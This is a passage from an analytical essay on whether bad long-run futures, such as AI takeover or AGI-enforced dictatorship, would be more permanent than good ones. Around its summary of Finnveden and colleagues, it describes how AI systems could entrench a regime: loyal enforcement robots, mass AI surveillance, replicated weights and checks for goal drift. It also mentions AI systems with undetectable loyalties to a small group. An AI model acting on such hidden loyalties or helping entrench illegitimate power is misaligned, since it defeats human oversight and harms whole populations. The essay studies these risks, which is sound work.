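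Such changes would count as recovery only if they made things better. An AI civilisation could replace one worthless goal with another indefinitely, and *b* would still be close to zero. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, offers some hope, because a very intelligent civilisation might discover those truths. But *Better Futures* warns that even if the best moral views exert some pull, that pull may be too weak to motivate anyone. So there is a fairly strong case that AI would keep control after a takeover, but a weaker case that the outcome would stay bad, because nobody knows what an AI civilisation would come to care about.

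### How an AGI could hold a constitution in place

The most detailed engineering argument that bad outcomes would last concerns rule by humans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, in a world where AI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't require superintelligent AI. MacAskill summarises the mechanism as four steps a dominant power could take to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

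First, the power aligns an AGI to the constitution, so that the AGI understands it and aims to enforce it. With only a written constitution, later readers must guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. An AGI could spend a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases, and if the technology existed, the founders could store digital copies of their minds. Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the alignment problem is easier than the general one because the AGI need only be about as capable as a human. It can also be slow and expensive, since a dominant power could ban competitors. A rough match with the founders' values may be good enough.

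Second, the power gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might have to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order or join a coup, and loyal machines would end that dependence. The machines would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal military AI.

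The most extreme option is to assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or somewhat greater, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output (own calculation). Finnveden and colleagues point out that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

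Third, the power stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places. Comparing copies makes small errors easy to correct. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine (own calculation). An earthquake or a meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies need to be far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then erase them all. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humans mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until sunlight returned.

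Fourth, the power periodically reloads the original AGI and asks it whether the working versions still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court. The check is necessary because an AGI has to keep learning as the world changes, and learning may alter its goals, especially if those goals are defined in terms whose meaning shifts.

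It can be hard to tell whether an AGI's values have drifted or it has learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several copies of the original AGI, presenting the evidence to each in a different order and comparing their conclusions. Less experienced systems could supervise those that have learned more, and the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to versions it had already tested. An institution that still feared drift could forbid philosophy, or halt all technological and social change so that the AGI never faced an unfamiliar problem.

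Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and resisting attack are solid, but are less sure that anyone could rule out drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to attempt it, and they all assume that the institution has already become dominant.

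MacAskill extends the mechanism to cases without a world ruler. A single country could use it within its own borders and might later become dominant. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

### Rulers who don't die and subjects who agree

AGI might also make some rulers immortal. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No successor with different ideas would take over, and everyone whose cooperation he needed would be a copy of him. Medicine might achieve part of this by stopping biological ageing.

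Ending ageing might not, by itself, keep dictators in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would rule for only four more years. A ruler who doesn't age can still lose a war or fall to a coup. Ending ageing would matter more for a ruler who also had loyal machines and no foreign enemies, because few other ways of losing power would remain.

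Rulers could also design the minds that come after them. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill therefore thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would be more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it in secret. A ruler who was certain that nobody would rebel would not need to spy on the population. Even without a dictator, a generation that was sure of its morals could build them into its successors, which would end whatever moral progress comes from young people taking a fresh look at things.

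People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences in a similar way. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith regardless of the evidence, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some preferences would lead people to preserve them, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish. Self-modification would have lasting effects on the world mainly if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

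### Fewer shocks, and longer terms in power

New technology has often upset established powers, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such shocks would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has made every major invention. Finnveden and colleagues think they might stop mattering earlier, because a coalition that already dominates the world and has any number of loyal AI systems could adopt each invention itself. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee floods, epidemics and their own mistakes.

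Foreign powers would remain a danger unless defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill isn't confident, but he thinks star systems would more likely than not be easy to defend. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, and the defender would probably see them coming long in advance. The attacker's information about targets would be years old, so the defender could protect them by moving them at random. The defender could also surround the system with dust to destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light, or could threaten to ruin the resources the attacker wanted.

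If these points are right, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely. If systems went to whoever reached them first, the balance of power when settlement began would become permanent, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement might begin early, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. But permanent ownership of territory would not by itself stop a society from changing, because ideas could still spread between star systems even if the systems' owners never changed.

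A ruler doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure ten years in power, use those years to secure the next twenty, and then do the same for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first term, and that chance halves in each later term, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10% in every term, they would have only about a 12% chance of surviving twenty terms, though those terms would last around ten million years (own calculations). The outcome depends on whether each term makes the next one safer, which nobody can know in advance.

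### Rot, rivals and aliens

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, no one is in charge, and competition among evolving groups eventually makes the fittest values the most common. He thinks immortality is far from enough to produce a takeover, since it is easy to imagine immortals who keep competing with one another.

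Hanson also doesn't think that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it consistently "rots". Finnveden and colleagues can partly answer this, because the institution they describe relies on loyal enforcement and repeated checks against an original as well as on immortality. Old software usually stops working because the systems around it change, and a dominant institution could slow or stop such changes. But this assumes the institution is dominant, and Hanson doubts that any one power would become so. Of the scenarios MacAskill offers, he thinks only Bostrom's, in which one AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, seems remotely capable of producing such a power.

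Another worry is that every copy could share the same flaw. Suppose a civilisation is committed to maximising pleasure, and one of its AIs finds what looks like a way to produce twice as much with the same resources. The argument for it is wrong, but all of the civilisation's AI systems find it convincing because they share a weakness in how they reason. The original and every copy would approve the plan, so a majority vote wouldn't catch the mistake, since voting only removes errors that voters make independently. The institution could ban dangerous arguments only if it recognised them. This kind of drift could defeat a tyrant's aims, but people might be no freer as a result.

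Competition between societies is the obstacle to permanence that Karnofsky takes most seriously. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he expects technology to weaken most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death and natural disasters. But technology might not stop societies from attacking one another, and a government with total control at home would still have to adapt to foreign threats. He gives three reasons why this pressure to adapt might not last. The first developer of AI that automates research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, and space settlements might turn out to be easy to defend. He says he is far from confident about the whole subject.

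Even if competition lasted, its long-run result might be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings crowd out the rest and do little but strive for resources. That would be a permanent bad outcome that nobody had chosen. Competition might also favor bad values over good ones, if kindness or leisure made a society weaker. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI could remove this effect, since AI systems might pursue power and resources equally well whatever their ultimate goals. A generous society could then compete as hard as a ruthless one and be generous with what it won. It is less clear whether that would hold for a society that also spent heavily on its people's comfort.

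Aliens could upset even a power that had no rivals on Earth. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues also use a timescale of billions of years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so this adds only about one in ten million per century to *b*. Such competition rules out literal permanence, but a dictatorship that lasted a billion years would be permanent enough for almost any practical purpose.

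### A ruler who has a change of heart

A regime that nobody can overthrow may still end if the ruler decides to end it. MacAskill thinks a world dictator may well prefer to entrench himself, but an immortal one would have a very long time to reconsider. With a 1% chance per century of stepping down, he would more likely than not have stepped down within ten thousand years.

To last for millions of years, a dictatorship therefore needs protection against the dictator as well as against everyone else. He could provide it by editing his own preferences or by giving an AGI a constitution that even he could not amend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goals they themselves could never change. MacAskill in effect replies that leaving those goals open to change can look reckless, because neither a fascist nor a communist would want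 to risk the other's eventual victory. The value of *b* for dictatorship depends heavily on which of these motives is stronger, which is a question of psychology rather than engineering.

### Good values would keep just as well

None of the four steps depends on the constitution's content. An AGI could enforce free elections and a ban on torture using the same stored copies and checks against an original that would serve a tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to protect basic human rights this way, or to build an institution that resists all change except through processes people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent later. MacAskill imagines that if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built institutions on the American founders' liberal ideas, the founders would have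 achieved something similar by accident.

The other mechanisms would also make good outcomes last. Immortality would preserve a wise leader as well as a cruel one, and easily defended star systems would protect a fair division of space as well as an unfair one. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts both voluntary and involuntary handovers to AI as possible moments of lock-in. If people handed power to AI systems with good values, the copying and error correction that would make a takeover hard to reverse would help keep those values in place. So for both takeover and dictatorship, the technology that would push *b* towards zero could do the same for *a*.

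Extinction is the exception because it lasts without anyone maintaining it, whereas humanity has to keep surviving through every later century. This gives some support to the view that bad AI outcomes are permanent and good ones are not, but only for AI transitions that kill everyone.

There are also limits on which good values people could make permanent. Some forbid this, so people who hold them might decline to use these tools. An order that promises to obey its citizens could also change if a new technology or idea led them to want something else, whereas a tyrant would have no such promise to keep. These differences come from the values, since the machines would enforce either kind of order.

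Karnofsky argues that a society opposed to lock-in would have many chances to change its mind over a long enough time, while a government that wanted lock-in could use technology to settle the future indefinitely, even if it held power for only a few years. That makes open futures less durable than fixed ones, whether the fixed ones are good or bad.

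## Whether a good outcome would stay open

Part of the asymmetry between bad and good outcomes comes from how they are defined. Existential catastrophes are permanent by definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses Nick Bostrom's term "OK outcome", which covers any outcome that avoids such a catastrophe. The term includes both a secure golden age and a world heading for its next crisis. Under these definitions, all bad outcomes are permanent and some good ones are open, whatever the facts about AI.

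### Gains as lasting as losses

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a problem with defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent and the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, even though it is the kind of event people most want the term to cover so that they can prevent it.

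They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. The regime's takeover is then one catastrophe, and a later event that removes the last hope of escape is another. They call the opposite, an event that greatly increases the future's expected value, an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Escaping from the regime would be one, and the origin of life on Earth probably was too.

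In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a similar example in which the dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If life under it has no value and overthrowing it would restore all the value lost, the takeover destroys 99% of the future's expected value, and a successful revolt multiplies what remains by a hundred. Neither definition requires the change to last, although changes this large usually come from effects on the whole future.

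Greaves also examines a common reading of "potential" as the value of the best future still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise. Someone who skips a party may lose the chance of a life with the person they would have met there, but nothing they do later can make an impossible future possible. Bad events would then cause irreversible losses, while good events could at best prevent further ones. Greaves rejects this reading, partly because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. On this reading, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would not reduce humanity's potential, since the best future could still happen.

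Even measured by expected value, success may not look equal and opposite to catastrophe. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If the future is worth 1 without such a catastrophe and 0 with one, its expected value today is five-sixths. A catastrophe would destroy all of that value, while avoiding catastrophe would raise it by only a fifth, too little to count as a eucatastrophe. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe were only one in six, success would multiply the expected value by six and easily count as a eucatastrophe (own calculations). The outcomes are equally permanent in both cases, and success looks modest in the first only because it was already likely.

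People also notice events more readily than things that don't happen. Greaves observes that someone might call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet a eucatastrophe, but not call it a catastrophe if humanity never built one. People could likewise overlook surviving the AI transition, because nothing in particular might happen on the day the danger passed.

### The last challenge, or the first of three stages

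The definitions don't specify what success would be like, and two influential books describe it very differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects the challenge to be humanity's last, even if humanity succeeds. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) described the book, humanity's one advantage is that it makes the first move. People have to set the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, so that they survive it. If everything depends on those conditions, success is final because people can't change the outcome later.

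Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, makes survival the first of three stages. Humanity reaches existential security, then spends a long period reflecting on what would be best, and only then sets about achieving its potential. To reach security, people have to get out of immediate danger, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire, and also change their norms and institutions so that such dangers never again pose a serious threat.

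Ord wants existential risk to keep falling, because even a low constant risk makes a very long future unlikely. If the risk started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because some work, such as building institutions to manage risk, helps in many later centuries. Humanity may also eventually run out of new technologies to invent, and so stop facing new dangers from them.

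The two views differ mainly over who makes decisions after the transition, and they could both be partly right. If people built a superintelligence that kept them safe and otherwise carried out whatever they later decided, meeting Bostrom's last challenge would begin Ord's long reflection. This depends on whether people can build a system that protects them without also making their decisions for them.

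MacAskill's later writing is closer to Ord's picture, but more flexible about the middle stage. The Forethought essay on viatopia compares this stage to a teenager's education, which keeps options open for someone who has no idea what they want to do in life. The essay suggests that a society might want very low catastrophic risk, wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, whatever it later aims for. The long reflection is one version of this stage.

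Supporters of a long reflection have proposed very different lengths for it. *Long reflection* lists proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. In an interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people working on the question for ten thousand years.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity could never reach the long reflection with its options intact. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection was supposed to consider. MacAskill also thinks people might enhance their intelligence before they start reflecting, but that would settle part of the question of what humans should become.

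Stocker also doubts that the reflection would last once it began. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain enormously, some group will be tempted to leave before the reflection ends. Once others expect this, they have less reason to wait. Preventing early departures might require authoritarian institutions, which people would again have had no chance to reflect on first.

The strongest reply Stocker considers is that the reflection could be very short. By one estimate, all the humans who ever lived have together performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations every second. But people would have to build that computer first, and they could make irreversible mistakes along the way. Stocker also doubts that moral philosophy is a problem that more computation can solve.

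His objections are strong against a period of reflection that begins with every option open, but weaker against Ord's proposal, which only asks people to postpone the boldest irreversible choices until they are reasonably confident about them. Humanity could settle a few questions early to reach safety and still leave most of the important ones open.

### How soon the later hinges would arrive

*Beyond Existential Risk* lists three later pivotal moments: the creation of a world government, the granting of legal rights to digital beings and the allocation of space. In Ord's view, people could put off at least the allocation of space for centuries. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives reasons to expect all three much sooner.

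A world government might arise without anyone intending to create one. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to any written constitution. If superintelligent labour then made up more than 99% of the economy, the board might in effect govern the world, and it would be up to the board whether to hand power back to elected governments. In that case, a company's articles of association or the small print of a treaty could determine, before AGI exists, who would hold this power.

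Space could also be allocated early. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight falling on Earth, so a country or company that claimed resources elsewhere in the solar system could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Forethought discusses the possibility of an economy doubling every six months. If its energy use doubled at the same rate, an economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth would need the sun's entire output within about 15 years (own calculation).

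Few people are preparing for that decision. Forethought attributes the lack of serious discussion to a belief that very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. Forethought also points out that the Outer Space Treaty names the Moon but groups everything else together, although the rest of the solar system holds vastly more resources.

How to treat digital beings may be the hardest decision to postpone, because any company running AI systems that might have moral status is already treating them in some way, with or without a law. The first policy chosen could also be hard to reverse. If digital beings could vote and copy themselves, they might soon outnumber human voters. If they had no rights, industries might come to depend on their unpaid work.

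If this is right, the later hinges come so soon after the danger of AI takeover that they are part of the AI transition. The same governments and companies would face them with roughly the same knowledge, and whoever won the first contest would have a large influence on the rest. Step 2 would then be true for only a few years.

All this depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast and hard to interrupt, and nobody has observed one. Governments also have some control over the timing. They could ban claims on space resources, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also slow AI development in general, which would delay many of these decisions at once.

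The United States and China each have a reason to race ahead if the other slows down. But Forethought thinks that leaders of both countries would probably dislike a change fast enough to threaten their own positions, and that each country could find out if the other broke an agreement. That makes cooperation easier, since each can respond repeatedly to the other's conduct. Limits on power stations and chip factories should be easier to verify than limits on software, because the buildings are visible and take time to build.

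Some ways of gaining time could also close off options. A country with a large lead in AI could slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken, but its lead might let it rule everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a single leading country where many companies and institutions share power.

People could also wrongly believe that the future was open. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else rationally keeps hoping to overthrow it. Something similar could be true of an apparently good outcome. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn, in work summarised by Forethought, that AI systems might have undetectable loyalties to a small group. A democracy with such systems in its army could hold free elections for years before the group chose to use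 the systems.

### What an open future is worth

An open future may be one that humanity can still lose or one that it can still improve. Continued danger makes success worth less because, as discussed earlier, a good state with a high exit rate tends not to last. Room for improvement can make success worth more, but only if people's later choices lead to a better result than would have happened without them.

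Suppose a society's future will be worth 0.6 unless it makes some momentous change. It might choose a change that raises the value to 0.9 or one that lowers it to 0.3. If both are equally likely, the average is still 0.6, so the freedom to choose adds nothing in expectation. A later period can therefore be pivotal without making the earlier success any more valuable. If the society instead has a 70% chance of choosing well, the average rises to 0.72 (own calculations), and the freedom to choose does add value.

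In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be worth keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher wrote about decisions on developing natural areas. If people leave a valley alone this year, they can still flood it next year after learning more, but they can't easily restore a valley they have already flooded. Someone who compares only the average benefits of flooding the valley and of leaving it alone misses the value of being able to act on new information, which economists call option value.

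To apply the idea to the long-run future, suppose that fixing humanity's course for good today would be worth 0.5 on average, and that waiting until people knew more would be worth 0.8 if no disaster ruined everything first. If the probability of such a disaster is *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.8, which exceeds 0.5 as long as *p* is below 37.5%.

The 37.5% has to cover the entire wait, so the allowance is generous if the wait is short but strict if it is long.

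| Length of the wait | Highest constant risk per century at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 14.5% |
| 1,000 years | 4.6% |
| 10,000 years | 0.47% |
| 1 million years | 0.0047% |

If the risk is 20% per century, the figure Thorstad uses for pessimists, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 210 years. This supports Ord's view that humanity should reach security before it begins a long reflection. Even at a risk of 1% per century, MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate would not be worthwhile, because humanity would probably not survive to finish it.

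The acceptable risk of interruption also depends on what the interruption would do. If it would permanently impose someone else's choice, worth 0.2, rather than destroy everything, waiting is better until the probability of interruption reaches 50%.

The most doubtful figure is the 0.8. MacAskill expects later people to choose better because even very clever and morally serious people have been confidently wrong, as Aristotle was when he defended slavery. Stocker replies that the philosophers of the long reflection might defend their own society's injustices just as blindly, especially if reaching that stage had depended on those injustices. Following Isaiah Berlin, he also suggests that there may be several good but incompatible ways to organise society, and no best one for further thought to discover.

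If Stocker is right, an informed choice might be only slightly better than an uninformed one. With a figure of 0.55 instead of 0.8, waiting would be better only if the total risk stayed below about 9% (own calculation). But his argument also weakens the case for choosing immediately, since people who disagree about the good life have reason not to let one group impose its view permanently. The option to wait is most valuable if power stays widely distributed, because a dictator who already knew what he wanted could refuse to learn anything that might change his mind.

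### A world government against bioterrorism

Security and openness can conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example called Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

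If *V* is the value of the future without the government, provided humanity survives, then the expected value is 0.99*V* without the government and 0.95*V* with it. Creating the government is safer but worse by 4% of *V*. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would create it anyway, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as one.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. Suppose instead that it would continue at 1% per century unless the government removed it completely. Without the government, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 95.1% over five centuries and 94.1% over six. If nearly all the value of the future came after that, the government would be the better choice for any danger lasting six centuries or more (own calculation). Small, permanent losses of freedom are easier to justify when they prevent a recurring danger.

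It could also go wrong in ways the 5% figure leaves out. A government strong enough to stop every terrorist group could also suppress every opposition party. If it had even a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny in which life was worth nothing, the expected loss would roughly double. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers its numbers only as an illustration, and nobody can measure the long-run loss from less moral diversity to within a few percentage points.

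Ord recognises a milder version of the conflict in *The Precipice*. He wants to lock in as little as possible, but he thinks protecting humanity's potential means locking in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe. He suggests making that commitment very hard, but not impossible, to overturn, as constitutions often are. Later generations could then correct a mistake, but they might also drop the protection while they still need it.

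### Commitments that expire

Another partial answer is to give new institutions an end date. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI made society change much faster, 20 years might contain centuries' worth of change, so the period could instead end after computers had performed a certain amount of work.

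Thomas Jefferson made a stronger proposal in a letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Enforcing it longer, he wrote, is an act of force and not of right.

A more practical example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating definitive ones, which came into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. It suggests temporary terms for AI rights, the use of space and the governance of an AGI project, because nobody yet knows the right answers.

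An end date could make the world government in the bioterrorism example worth creating. Suppose the government removes the 1% danger for good, does little harm while it rules, and either steps down on time or stays forever, which would mean a 5% loss. Creating it is then worthwhile if the chance that it steps down is above 80% (own calculation). That is a demanding condition for a government that can monitor everyone.

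The end date would be hard to enforce. Intelsat's members could put pressure on each other in other ways, but after AGI the leading power might not need anyone's cooperation. An AGI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely could also enforce the clause that ended it, and could refuse to obey officials who tried to stay in power past the end date. But people would then depend on the AGI to keep upholding the clause, so its goals would have to stay fixed.

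End dates also weaken good commitments. If a ban on dangerous pathogens came up for renewal every 20 years and each vote had a 1% chance of failing, the ban would have about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years. End dates therefore suit rules that people are unsure about, such as those on who owns the asteroids, better than rules whose absence could kill everyone.

### Aligning every new generation

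Alignment may pose the same problem. Aligning one AI system doesn't guarantee that its successor will be aligned, so a good outcome could depend on succeeding again with each more capable generation. If each generation has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of getting through 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At one generation a year, that would take 50 years. This calculation and the ones below are original to this reference.

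The result changes a great deal with the assumptions behind it.

| How failures behave | Chance of getting through 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Each generation has a 1% chance of irreversible failure | about 60% |
| As above, but people catch and undo nine failures in ten | about 95% |
| The chance starts at 1% and halves with each generation | about 98% |
| The chance starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth with each generation | about 30% |

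The risk might fall because aligned AI systems could help build and test their successors, and because people would learn from earlier attempts. It might rise because each generation would be harder for the previous one to understand, and a more capable system could do more damage before anyone noticed. The failures might also share a cause. If 1% is the chance that the basic method has a fatal flaw, and the method otherwise always works, humanity faces that risk only once and has a 99% chance of getting through however many generations follow.

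A misaligned AI civilisation would face the same problem, but its failures might only replace one worthless goal with another, whereas a civilisation with good values would usually lose something valuable. Repeated alignment failures would therefore raise the exit rate from the good state far more than from the bad one. This is a reason to expect good AI outcomes to be less permanent than bad ones, but it also makes success less valuable, because most of the changes that remain possible would be for the worse.

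People could avoid the problem by refusing to build anything more capable than a system they already trusted. They would also have to stop everyone else from building such a system, for as long as anyone had the chips and the knowledge. That might take something much like the strong world government, and this time the danger would have no obvious end.

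## Historical evidence on how long good and bad arrangements last

The history of governments offers a way to check whether bad arrangements tend to outlast good ones. Political scientists have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of dictatorships and democracies. We can use these dates to estimate, at least for ordinary politics, the exit rates *a* and *b* that were assumed in the models. Treating democracy as the good state and dictatorship as the bad one is crude, but few other arrangements have such detailed records.

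### How long dictatorships last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies every autocratic regime that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by its written or unwritten rules about which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran's monarchy therefore counts as one regime under two shahs, and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 counts as another.

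One dataset covers 280 dictatorships, which together ruled for 4,587 country-years (one country observed for one year). In 2010, 54 were still in power and the other 226 had broken down, so about 5% broke down in an average year (own calculation). The rate was about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. The median regime lasted 14 years.

Those figures overstate *b*, however, because a country escapes the bad state only by becoming a democracy, and more than half of the breakdowns replaced one dictatorship with another. Geddes and colleagues also measured unbroken runs of autocracy using the Polity project's ratings, which score countries on a scale from hereditary monarchy to consolidated democracy. The median run lasted 28 years, which corresponds to a *b* of about 2.4% a year.

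### How long democracies last

*What Makes Democracies Endure?* counted regime changes in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It recorded 40 transitions to dictatorship among 101 democracies and 50 transitions to democracy among 123 dictatorships, or about two transitions for every five regimes of each type. These proportions are not rates, because the two types may have been observed for different lengths of time. Across both types, there were 90 transitions in 4,318 country-years, or about 2.1% a year.

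If both *a* and *b* were 2.1% a year, then after a century a country that started as a democracy would be only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to be a democracy than one that started as a dictatorship (own calculation).

This average covers both rich and poor democracies, and the rich ones have lasted much longer. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi estimated that a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 had an expected life of eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 had an expected life of 18. According to *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival*, they found democracies above $6,055 essentially impregnable. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* lists Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand as the wealthiest democracies ever to have reverted to autocracy, so a country can be fairly prosperous,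 though not among the richest, and still lose its democracy.

Treisman (2021) found in *Is democracy in danger?* that democracies were less likely to break down if they were richer, had faster-growing economies or had been democratic for longer. In his model based on the Polity ratings, doubling a country's income is associated with about a one-third lower risk of breakdown (own calculation). He offers these correlations as a basis for forecasting, not as proof of what causes democracies to survive.

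Good Authority, a political science website, gives estimates for the United States from a model of this type. The yearly risk of democratic breakdown reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century but had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The table compares that figure with the others, assuming each yearly rate stays constant.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting a century |
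|---|---|---|
| Military dictatorship | 13% | about 1 in a million |
| Democracy with income below $1,000 | 12.5% | about 1 in 600,000 |
| Democracy with income of $1,001–2,000 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Average autocratic regime | 5% | 0.6% |
| Unbroken run of autocracy | 2.4% | 8% |
| Autocratic monarchy | 2% | 13% |
| US democracy in 2016 | 0.033% | 97% |

Even the last of these falls far short of permanence. If American democracy had a 1 in 3,000 chance of ending each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 2,000 years.

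The estimate may also be too low. Good Authority puts the risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 at 78 times the American figure, or only about 2.6%, yet Hitler took power the following year. It puts the risk in Chile in 1972, a year before Pinochet's coup, at about 7%. A model that uses income, growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries can fail to predict what is about to happen in a particular country.

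Scholars still disagree about the American case. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) again finds that the probability of breakdown is extremely low. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories and closer attention to history would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the United States. Both could be right, since a democracy can deteriorate a good deal without becoming a dictatorship.

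### Which state countries leave more easily

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, dated more than 1,900 regimes of all types between 1789 and 2016. They found that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features broke down more often than full democracies or full autocracies.

Full democracies were also more durable than full autocracies. In the study's main model for the whole period, the risk of breakdown peaks at a score of about 0.3 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. For countries with the same income, growth, population and regime age, the odds of breakdown are about 13 times as high at a score of 0.1 as at 0.9 (own calculations from the published coefficients). The exact ratio depends on the simple curve that the model fits, and for 1798–1881 the relationship between score and breakdown is too uncertain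 to support any conclusion.

The share of countries that are democracies provides another check. In the two-state model, if *a* and *b* stay constant for long enough, the share of countries in the good state settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). Treisman reports that a record 61% of countries were democracies by the Polity measure in 2018. If that were the settled share, *b* would be about 1.6 times *a* (own calculation).

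The real rates have not been constant, and the end of the Cold War changed many countries at once. But democracies have become more common over the past two centuries. If dictatorships never ended and democracies sometimes did, democracies would gradually have disappeared. For ordinary politics, the record therefore does not support the idea that bad arrangements are permanent and good ones fragile. Rich, long-established democracies have been the most durable arrangement in the table.

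### What the breakdown rates leave out

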